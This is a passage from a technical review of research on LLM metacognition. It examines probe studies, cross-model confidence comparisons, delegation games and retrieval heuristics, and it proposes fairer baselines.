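However, the signal is weak. The percentages Ashuach and colleagues report alongside the leads imply that the targets' own probes scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on factual disagreements at the best layer. The same kind of probe scored 0.75 or more on the full TriviaQA set.

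### How the selection handicaps the peer

Choosing disagreements does more than remove the peer's advantage from agreement. It turns the peer's private signal around. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions and agree on 80 of them:

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 40 | 10 |
| B wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose B's hidden states perfectly encode whether B will be right, and A's hidden states contain nothing that helps predict A's results. A researcher trains one probe on each model's states to predict whether A will be right. The probe on B's states learns to predict that A will be right exactly when B will be. This rule works on the 80 of 100 questions where both models are right or both are wrong, and fails on the 20 where only one is right.

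| Probe predicting A's results | AUROC, all 100 questions | AUROC, 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| A's own states, no useful information | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B's states, which encode whether B is right | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A's own probe goes from trailing by 0.30 to leading by 0.50, although A has no self-knowledge. The lead reflects B's information about B, but the disagreement test would make it appear that A has privileged access.

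Ashuach and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They didn't train probes only on the disagreements because the two models' results are perfectly opposed there, and a probe could succeed by inverting the peer's signal. But the results are just as opposed when the probes are tested. If a probe learned from the full set that Gemma's success predicts Llama's success, it is tested only on questions where Gemma's success means Llama's failure.

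They also address the objection that disagreements tend to be harder questions, which might favour a model's own probe. They answer that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, whereas the peer probes lost more. This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but it doesn't count against the reversal, which predicts that the peer probes will lose more.

The absence of a lead in mathematics is better evidence for the method, because it shows that selecting disagreements doesn't automatically produce a lead. It doesn't rule out the reversal, though, because selection can make a peer's signal misleading only if the peer has one. Before a model starts on a maths problem, its hidden states may hold little information about whether its own working will succeed, in which case selection has no signal to reverse.

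Both explanations therefore predict a lead on factual questions and none on mathematics. They also predict that the lead will grow in later layers, as Ashuach and colleagues found. If a model's memory signal builds up as it processes a question, a peer's misleading signal will build up in the same way.

The reversal probably isn't the whole explanation. It can push a peer's score below 0.5, but it can't raise the score of the target's own probe above 0.5. At the best layer, those probes scored slightly above 0.5 on every factual dataset. The peers scored about 0.48 to 0.55, so any reversal was far weaker than in the toy example.

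Information in the question could still explain part of the advantage of the targets' own probes. If Gemma is better than Llama at sport and worse at geography, the topic alone will help predict which of them is right when they disagree. A question-only baseline scored on the same disagreements would show how much of the 0.53 to 0.59 the question doesn't explain.

Even the reversal requires some information specific to a model, or at least information that tracks the peer's results more closely than the target's. The factual results are therefore reasonable evidence that hidden states contain some information about what each model has stored, but the size of the leads is a poor measure of how much information they contain.

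A fairer test would remove the agreement without reversing it. In the toy example, a researcher could draw ten questions from each of the four cells. B would then be right on half the questions that A gets right and half of those that A gets wrong, so B's signal would not predict whether A is right. Both probes would score 0.5, which is the correct result when A has no self-knowledge. If A's states encoded whether A was right, A's own probe would still score well.

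If the researcher balanced only the test questions, the peer probe would still be at a disadvantage. It would rely on a signal that was no longer useful, and the noise from that signal could obscure what the probe had learned about the question. Balancing the training questions in the same way would train the probe to ignore the signal.

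## Comparing confidence judgements across many models

A crossed design trains two models to predict each other. Researchers can avoid this training by asking many models the same questions and checking whether differences in confidence match differences in results. Moran and Whiting did this between February and April 2026 with 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

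They were looking for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's capacity to assess its own capabilities on individual items. The assessment must be specific to that model and go beyond any signal that models share, so doubting an answer about medieval history because the subject is hard for everyone doesn't count. The model must also make the assessment without exercising the capability in question, which rules out doing a sum to find out whether it can.

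The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, without its Wikipedia passages), exam questions (MMLU-Pro, without the answer options), legal contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH, which the paper calls MathBench), olympiad mathematics (OmniMath) and scientific programming (SciCode). Before attempting each item, a model wrote a brief explanation and then answered yes or no to whether it could succeed. Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no answers because some developers don't reveal token probabilities and models use rating scales differently.

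### A shared difficulty factor

Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same order and still give different confidence judgements, because one has a higher threshold for answering yes. For example, model A might answer yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to only 40, all of them among A's 80.

| | A says yes | A says no |
|---|---|---|
| B says yes | 40 | 0 |
| B says no | 40 | 20 |

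The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for the difference in how often the models answer yes. It assumes that each model has a hidden confidence score that follows a bell curve, and that the model answers yes when the score is above a cut-off. The calculation sets each model's cut-off from how often it answers yes, then finds the correlation between the hidden scores that would make both models answer yes to the same question as often as they did. In this example the correlation is 1, because the same model answers yes every time they disagree.

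Moran and Whiting calculated this for every pair of models and used factor analysis to find the single factor that accounts for the most variation in the results. This factor accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. They interpret it as a sense of difficulty that the models share, with each model having its own threshold for answering yes.

A second factor accounted for another 29% on SQuAD, but it probably doesn't reflect a second kind of judgement. Models that almost always say yes, or almost always say no, give noisy correlations, and this noise shows up as a second factor. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, which describes an earlier stage of the project with 19 models, reports a similar second factor even when each model's answers are shuffled across questions.

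The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the other benchmarks. On LegalBench, the first two factors were almost equal, at 36% and 31%, and both were larger than those from shuffled answers. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the correlations did not fit the assumption of bell-shaped scales, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

Pareto AI also tried to reproduce the shared factor inside one model, Mistral-7B. The researchers computed the average difference between its hidden states when it said yes and when it said no, then added varying amounts of this difference to its activations. By changing only the amount, they could match the answers of any of the 19 models about 80% of the time.

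That figure needs a baseline too. Two models that each say yes to 80% of questions at random will agree on 68% of them, and always saying yes would match either model 80% of the time. The amount needed also closely followed each target's threshold, but that is expected if adding more of the "yes" direction produces more yeses.

Even a single shared factor in the confidence judgements wouldn't rule out self-knowledge, because the models also tended to succeed on the same questions. One factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in their SQuAD results, so twenty models that knew their own abilities perfectly would also produce confidence judgements with one dominant factor. Testing for self-knowledge requires comparing the judgements with the results.

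### Does the more confident model do better?

If model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, A should be more likely to get it right. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration. For each question, they subtract B's confidence from A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and do the same for whether each model answered correctly. They then measure the correlation between the two sets of differences with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and corrects for ties.

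An example helps to show what the values mean. Suppose two equally accurate models answer 1,000 questions and give different confidence judgements on 200, with each model the more confident on half of these. On 100 of the 200, the models are both right or both wrong, and on the other 100 only one is right. Where their confidence is the same, each model is right alone on 100 questions. If the more confident model wins 80 of the 100 decisive questions, tau is 0.23. The observed averages correspond to much narrower margins:

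| Benchmark | Mean tau across pairs of models | Equivalent wins and losses for the more confident model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.037 | 55 to 45 |
| OmniMath | 0.025 | 53 to 47 |
| MathBench | 0.072 | 59 to 41 |

Pairwise calibration is closely related to the self-advantage in a crossed design. The covariance between the two sets of differences equals how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, minus how well it tracks the other model's results. If P is performance and C is confidence:

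cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B) − cov(P_B, C_A)

A value near zero means that A's confidence says about as much about B's results as about A's own.

Moran and Whiting compared the observed values with two null distributions, which show the tau values expected if particular relationships were absent. For the base-rate-matched null, they shuffled both models' confidence judgements and results separately across questions. This preserves each model's rates of yes judgements and correct answers but removes every relationship between them, so the average tau is about zero. The observed averages were slightly higher, a statistically significant difference.

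The calibration-preserving null shuffles each model's questions but keeps its confidence and result for each question together. Each model's confidence still tracks its own results as well as before, but no longer tracks the other model's. In the equation, the first two terms remain and the last two become zero. This null shows how high tau would be if none of the models' calibration were shared. The observed averages were well below that level, except on MathBench.

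Moran and Whiting conclude that almost all calibration is shared. Tau values below the second null show only that some of it is shared, since any common sense of difficulty would lower tau. The stronger conclusion depends on how close the observed values are to zero.

Even the small positive values may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose B refuses every question and always reports zero confidence. Subtracting B's zeros leaves A's confidence and results unchanged, so tau measures A's ordinary calibration, which could come entirely from recognising hard questions. Smaller differences in ability can have a similar effect. When Moran and Whiting looked only at pairs of models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

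### Solving the problem to judge it

The MathBench signal came mainly from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason step by step and the other hadn't. The median tau in these pairs was 0.129. Neither pairs of two reasoning models nor pairs of two non-reasoning models showed a significant signal.

Moran and Whiting attribute this to the reasoning models' tendency to solve a problem when asked whether they can. They wrote a program to detect this, which flags explanations with at least three of five features: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute" or "simplify", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. It flagged reasoning models far more often. They checked a sample by hand but had no labelled examples for measuring the program's accuracy.

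Their explanation for the MathBench signal is plausible, but the lack of signal between two reasoning models is harder to interpret than they suggest. They expected no signal if both models were computing the answer. But if each model tried the problem and detected whether it had succeeded, the models' confidence should differ where their results do. Perhaps both models solved most of the problems and answered yes to nearly all of them, leaving few differences to measure. A more direct test would be to remove the flagged responses and check whether the signal disappears, or to ask for the verdict before any explanation. Yax and colleagues avoided this issue by reading confidence from a probe before the model could write any working.

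Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) treat working through a problem as a legitimate way to become better calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, they compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, sometimes even when they were less accurate. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The models rated their confidence after answering, so solving the problem was part of the task.

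In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long DeepSeek R1-32B reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence rating. Across 270 questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning helped the model judge its answers, raising the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 51% to 53%.

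Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured how uncertain it was about what DeepSeek's final answer would be. With the longest reasoning, this uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its certainty and instead derives its confidence from the alternatives it writes down. However, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so GPT-4o-mini didn't simply recover DeepSeek's confidence and may have drawn on its own knowledge of the subject.

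Whether solving the problem counts as cheating depends on the claim. An attempt gives a model information specific to itself, since another model's attempt might go differently. But if the model writes out the attempt, a reader can use it too, which makes it poor evidence of privileged access. A verdict given after an attempt is also of little use to a router meant to save the computation an attempt requires, because the model has already done that computation.

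Moran and Whiting's ban on exercising the capability works better for mathematics than for memory. Hampton's private mechanisms and Koriat's cues both depend on trying to remember something, so a test that excluded every such attempt would exclude much of what psychologists study. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to give calibrated confidence, takes a more practical approach. It treats confidence before and after reasoning as estimates based on different information and gives each its own training target.

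### Three rival predictors

A single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence, so Moran and Whiting also asked one model per benchmark (two on SQuAD) the same question 20 times at a temperature of 1. They used the share of yes answers as each model's confidence score and compared it with the consensus, the share of all the models that answered yes when asked once.

The third predictor was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that combines weighted features into a probability. One version used only 19 features of the question, such as its length and whether it contained mathematical notation. Another added 21 features of the model's explanation of its confidence, including counts of words such as "maybe", "because" and "wait". The researchers trained the regression on some questions and tested it on others.

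| AUROC for predicting the model's results | Own yes-rate | Consensus | Question features | Question and explanation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
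| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The regression given the question and the explanation had the same text as the model did when it gave its verdict. It beat the model's yes-rate on LegalBench, MathBench and MMLU-Pro, and on SQuAD for one of the two models. Moran and Whiting infer that models' explanations contain useful signs of uncertainty that the models don't use in their verdicts. In mathematics, for example, a long explanation tended to precede a wrong answer.

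But the regression had learned from marked answers, while the model had received no feedback on its results. On LegalBench, the question features alone scored 0.662, so much of the regression's lead there does not come from the explanation. Adding the explanation raised the score by 0.055 to 0.181 on every benchmark except SciCode. The cues the regression learned were often specific to one kind of task. Regressions trained on one benchmark and tested on another mostly scored near 0.5, except between the two mathematics benchmarks and from SQuAD to LegalBench.

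Two further versions of the regression took the model's attempted answer as an input, and one of them reached 0.858 on SciCode. Both versions had more information than the model had when it gave its verdict, so their results can't show that the model overlooked anything.

The consensus beat the model's own yes-rate in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they were nearly tied. This is striking because the consensus comes mostly from models judging their own abilities. In a similar comparison by Nelson and colleagues, students' own feelings of knowing predicted their results better than other people's did.

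The consensus isn't an equal-information baseline either. It averages the judgements of up to 20 models, including the one it is predicting, which cancels out individual errors. Asking one model 20 times cancels only the random variation between its responses, not its consistent mistakes. A model with some private information could therefore predict less accurately than the consensus. To test for private information, researchers could remove the model's vote from the consensus, then check whether adding the model's own confidence improves the prediction.

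The models might also have done better if the 20 samples had been used differently. Moran and Whiting used them to repeat the confidence verdict rather than the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was a better signal than its stated confidence, with about twice the resolution, although it took about ten times as much compute. None of the models in the table had dedicated reasoning training.

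### How much the method could miss

Moran and Whiting give another argument that confidence fails where self-knowledge would matter most. They gave each question a score on the main confidence factor and another on the main performance factor. On SQuAD, the two scores correlated at 0.591, but the correlation fell to 0.230 when they kept only "contentious" questions, on which 10% to 90% of models answered yes and 10% to 90% were right.

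Removing the easiest and hardest questions would lower the correlation even if confidence were equally informative throughout. Height predicts weight less well among people who are all between 170 and 175 centimetres tall, for the same reason. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is constant, a correlation r becomes

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the remaining spread of scores on one scale as a fraction of the original. For 0.591 to fall to 0.230 in this way, k would have to be about 0.32. With a bell-shaped distribution, this would mean dropping more than half the questions from the two ends.

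The reported figures don't show whether the filter was that severe. Moran and Whiting report that 1,015 SQuAD questions remained, but they sampled only 1,000. The formula also doesn't allow for the filter acting on both scales at once. Moran and Whiting could check by applying the same filter to simulated data in which confidence is equally informative for every question.

Most of the other correlations also fell towards zero. The clear exception was on MathBench, where Moran and Whiting showed models a worked solution with the answer removed, then asked those that answered correctly whether they could have done so without the solution. The correlation for these judgements fell only from 0.360 to 0.344 after filtering, so in this version, at least, confidence remained related to performance on contentious questions.

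Yes-or-no answers also lose information. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 55% sure may both say yes, which pairwise calibration records as a tie. If confidence follows a bell curve, splitting it into yes and no at the median lowers its correlation with another continuous quantity by about 20%, and splitting it so that 90% of answers are yes lowers the correlation by about 40%. Unlike tetrachoric correlation, pairwise calibration isn't designed to correct for this loss. Small amounts of self-knowledge would change only the judgements closest to the threshold between yes and no.

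The results are therefore good evidence against a large, easily reported form of individuated metacognition, but not against a weak one. Ashuach and colleagues found that models' own probes had a small lead on factual disagreements, though a model may be unable to report what a probe can detect.

Graded ratings can be collected at a similar scale. *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026) collected confidence ratings from 0 to 100 from 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. Discrimination was highest in applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.742. This subject area ranked first or second out of six for 21 of the 33 models. Each AUROC was calculated for a single model, so the results don't show whether the more confident of two models does better.

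### Evidence from later studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of Moran and Whiting's study by December 2026, but later work is relevant to parts of it. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's uncertainty predicts other models' failures. They rewrote each mathematics problem in seven ways, for example by translating it into Chinese or putting the options in a table, and measured how often the model's answers differed. They compared this with the share of other models that got the original problem wrong.

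The average correlation was 0.557 on one set of problems and 0.532 on another. Among problems the model answered correctly, the averages were 0.550 and 0.423. How much a model wavers on a problem is therefore related to how hard that problem is for other models, even when the model itself succeeds. This supports the idea of shared difficulty, although correlations of this size leave room for differences between models.

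Newer models also differ in average confidence, and these differences don't match their accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their authors' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. With only three texts, these results show little about models' self-knowledge in general, and a correlation is hard to measure when a model gives nearly the same rating every time.

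*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), however, found some evidence of introspective access, which it calls genuine but weak. It compared models' confidence with how famous each question's subject was and with whether the model had known the fact when first asked. For obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame but slightly higher for facts the model had known (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variation). Some obscure facts are easier than others for every model, so this correlation could still reflect shared difficulty. Controlling for how many other models knew each fact would help to separate introspection from shared difficulty.

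## Tuned heuristics for deciding when to answer, delegate or seek help

A model can show self-knowledge through its choices as well as its confidence ratings. If it keeps the questions it would get right and hands the others to a teammate, the pair can score higher than either would alone. But a simple rule might choose which questions to keep just as well.

### The rules a policy has to beat

The simplest rules are to answer every question or to delegate every question. Another is to delegate a fixed share of questions at random. Tuned heuristics use information about the question itself, such as its domain, its length or how well known its topic is. For example, a rule might delegate every question longer than 60 words because that cut-off worked best on a separate set of questions.

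Suppose a test has 50 questions from an easy domain, where the model gets 90% right, and 50 from a hard domain, where it gets 30% right. Its teammate gets 70% right in both.

| Policy | Easy domain | Hard domain | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Delegate a random half | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Always delegate | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Delegate only the hard domain | 45 | 35 | 80 |
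| Delegate only the questions the model would get wrong | 48.5 | 39.5 | 88 |

Random delegation can't beat the better of the two constant rules, because each extra delegated question changes the expected total by the same amount. The best fixed rate here is therefore 100%. Random delegation is a more useful baseline when help is limited or expensive. If a model may delegate only 20 questions, it should at least beat the 62 points it would get on average by picking 20 at random.

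A model that scores 78 comfortably beats both constant rules, but the score doesn't show that it can tell which individual questions it will get wrong. It would get the same score by following the domain rule on all but five of the hard questions and answering those five itself. A model that ignored the domains but detected 26 of its 40 errors would also score about 78 (60 + 26 × 0.7). To tell these models apart, a researcher has to check, within each domain, whether the questions the model answered itself are ones it tends to get right.

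Real self-knowledge may also add very little to the total. Suppose the model can pick out ten questions in the hard domain and gets nine of them right. If it answers these itself instead of delegating them, it earns nine points rather than the seven its teammate would have earned, so the total rises only from 80 to 82.

Researchers sometimes cite a pattern as evidence of self-awareness when the domain rule would produce the same pattern. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), a system of several language-model agents delegated 10.5% of easy tasks, 25.5% of medium ones and 41.5% of hard ones. The paper attributes the system's delegation to "metacognitive self-awareness", but a rule based only on task difficulty would also delegate more of the hard tasks.

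When the model should delegate also depends on the penalty for asking for help. If a right answer earns one point and asking for help loses *c* points, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds the teammate's accuracy minus *c*. In the example, the threshold is 70% with no penalty and 50% with a penalty of 0.2 points. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a more general version of this calculation, mostly in simulation, and finds that it fails when the model's estimates of its own success are badly calibrated.

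Models don't share a sensible default threshold for deciding when to act. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred thresholds from models' decisions to act or to pass a case to a person, and found that the thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. A model can therefore get a low total score because its threshold is badly placed, even when it has good information about its own chances of success.

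### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025) tested this kind of choice with the Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026. He modelled the game on the opt-out tests psychologists give to animals, and ran it on 17 models released since early 2024.

Each model first answered all the questions alone, which gave a record of what it got right. The game then began with 50 other questions. The prompt showed the model its own answers to these and told it which ones its simulated teammate had got right. The model could then answer each new question or delegate it, aiming to get as many right as possible between the two of them. It never had to state its confidence.

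The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effect of the subject from that of the format.

To see whether the decisions reflected the model's own knowledge, Ackerman measured how closely they tracked its earlier results after controlling for surface features. The measure is a partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two quantities once the effects of other variables have been subtracted from both. His controls were:

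- the domain and human-rated difficulty of each GPQA question
- the topic and type of answer for each SimpleQA question
- the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters
- where token probabilities were available, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

The last control addresses general difficulty, but none of the controls can remove the effect of a feature nobody has listed, such as how obscure the names in a question are.

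Many of the models' decisions were still weakly related to their earlier results. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, and few models showed a significant relationship on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Earlier correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer or guess a right one. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options in the first test. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Entropy was available only for multiple-choice questions, and only for models whose developers reveal token probabilities.

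The 0.3 reflects how well a model's choices matched what it could do, while the 0.5 reflects how closely they followed its uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty was justified. In these models, the top token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that followed its uncertainty perfectly would have made many poor choices.

Surface features often predicted delegation as accurately as entropy or earlier correctness did, but the models used these features badly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, even though they did better than average on those questions. A tuned heuristic would have used the same features better, because a researcher would have fitted it to the model's actual results.

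Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a team score above both its own accuracy and its teammate's. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team score was well below the higher of those two accuracies, so the model would have done better to answer everything or delegate everything.

Sonnet's result beats the constant rules, but Ackerman didn't compare it with a fitted rule, so it could be like the 78 in the example. A researcher could use the answers from the first test to build a question-only baseline that delegates whenever the model's predicted chance of success is below the teammate's accuracy, then check whether Sonnet beats it.

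Low team scores don't rule out self-knowledge either. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered all 50 opening questions correctly, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. The models were also inconsistent. When they chose to answer, their answer differed from the one they gave in the first test nearly 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions when the prompt allowed it to. It had never been told its score in the opening phase, but it estimated that score at 22% when explaining its decision on one question and 64% on another.

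Ackerman ran two variations that help rule out simpler explanations. In the main game, the model picks an answer or delegates in a single step, so it might delegate merely because no answer stands out. The same response competition complicates opt-out tests on animals. In a stricter variation, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. Among a few models that had done well in the main game, the relationship with entropy generally remained but was weaker.

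The other variation had no teammate. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing earned nothing. The models' decisions depended more on their estimates of how hard the question would be for people in general than they did in the Delegate Game. The Delegate Game therefore seems to reduce reliance on general difficulty, but not eliminate it.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict what it would say. The model sees a question from the first test, with a message that its previous answer was wrong (which may not be true) and an instruction to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said to avoid repeating it.

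A change of answer isn't enough to show that the model did this, because models often change their answers when the prompt changes. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt, which said that the response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. He then calculated how much of the possible increase over this baseline the model had achieved:

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt)

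If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. Many of the models had a positive lift, but at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

The neutral prompt controls well for the effect of asking twice, but it can't rule out other strategies. A player that picked at random from four options would change its answer 75% of the time, for a lift of 0.69 in the example. None of the models changed its answers that often, so random guessing would have beaten all of them on change rate without any self-knowledge. Ackerman dealt with this by working out what other results each strategy would produce.

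| Strategy | What it predicts | What Ackerman found |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | On questions the model first got wrong, accuracy no better than chance | Nearly all models beat chance |
| Choose an implausible option | The model's original second choice appears no more often than chance | Most models favoured their second choice, but some didn't |
| Add random noise | Higher entropy than in the first test | True of several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3 |
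| Predict and avoid the original answer | The original second choice appears more often than chance | True of most models |

On both multiple-choice sets, three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had a positive lift that none of the rival strategies could explain. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, reports that when GPT-4o changed its answer on the factual questions, it moved to its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with one in three by chance. On the science questions it did so 44% of the time, much closer to chance.

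The table leaves out at least one possibility. A message that the answer was wrong might simply weaken the leading option, so that the model switches to its second choice when the two are close and otherwise repeats its answer. This would explain why models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at first, which Ackerman found in every model and considered unlike what a person would do. But moderately weakening the leading option should usually make the probabilities more even, and those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o became less even, so this doesn't fully explain the results for those two models.

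A model that passes every test in the table might still be avoiding the answer that most models would give. To check this, a researcher could tell one model that *another* model's answer was wrong and ask it to choose a different answer. If it avoided the other model's answers as reliably as its own, the game would show that it can predict a typical answer, but not that it has privileged access to its own.

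### Passing questions to other models and to people

Model routers, which choose one of several models to answer each question, show how well a carefully tuned heuristic can do. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. One of the simplest was nearest-neighbour search, which finds the past questions whose embeddings are most similar to the new question's and picks the model that did best on them. The models it picked answered 76.95% of questions correctly on average, compared with 77.01% for the best method. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) also found that nearest-neighbour search matched or beat more complex routers.

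Nearest-neighbour search is therefore a strong, easily built baseline for a model that delegates based on its own confidence. A model still has room to beat it. A perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, would score 10 to 30 points higher than the best real router on each benchmark. Little of this gap comes from lucky guesses, since most of it remained when Lu and colleagues judged each model by the majority of ten attempts. They suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt at the question.

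*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that coding agents need and tests whether they ask a person for it. Agents completed 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark scores their questions on precision as well as recall, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. But as with the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a careful reader could spot what is missing without knowing anything about the agent.

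### Deciding when to look something up

A system can also seek help by retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt. Retrieval takes time and costs money, and irrelevant documents can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The basic rules are to never retrieve, always retrieve, or retrieve for a random share of questions.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, showed early on how well a rule can decide when to use retrieval without any input from the model. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, such as who directed a film, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. With one retrieval system, GPT-3 got 34% of the questions right without retrieval and 41% with it. Retrieval corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and introduced an error on 10%,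 so using it only where it helped would have given 51%.

Their rule retrieved a document whenever the subject's popularity was below a threshold. They fitted a separate threshold for each type of question, such as directors or birthplaces, on a development set. The best version, which also used background passages written by GPT-3 itself, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule depended on the model only through the fitted thresholds, which led small models to retrieve almost every time and GPT-3 to retrieve for only 40% of questions with one of the retrieval systems.

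*Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared asking a model whether it needed additional information with using a heuristic to decide when to retrieve it. The heuristic used nearest-neighbour search to find similar questions and checked whether retrieval had helped with those.

| Average score on five datasets | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
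|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 65.48 | 67.89 |
| Always retrieve | 66.36 | 67.77 |
| Ask the model | 65.77 | 67.92 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 68.15 | 70.62 |

Asking the model was no better than a constant rule. Wang and colleagues describe all their methods as ways to elicit the model's self-knowledge, but the most successful one uses only the question and past results, so it is a question-only baseline. It could also draw on marked examples, whereas the model gave its opinion without them.

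Later systems mostly use the model's uncertainty instead of its opinion. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes a typical procedure for multiple-choice questions. The model first answers without documents. If its top option is far enough ahead of the next one, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, the system retrieves five documents and the model answers again.

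Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested whether 27 features of the question could replace such measures. These include the popularity of the people and things the question mentions, how often their names appear in a large body of text, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison. They used Llama 3.1 8B and datasets of 500 questions each. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

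| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty rule | Best question-side rule | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 16.4 |

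The question-side column covers single groups of features. It leaves out one group that Marina and colleagues count as external, because that group comes from a language model's ratings of its own knowledge of each person or thing.

Marina and colleagues conclude that question features do about as well as uncertainty, which is true mainly because neither does much better than a constant rule. The best uncertainty rule beat the better constant rule by at most 1.6 points, or eight questions out of 500, and the best question-feature rule beat it by at most 0.4. Picking the best of several rules after seeing the results inflates both margins. On most datasets the question-feature rules retrieved almost every time and, as would be expected, matched the score for always retrieving. Their practical advantage is that the model doesn't have to answer the question first.

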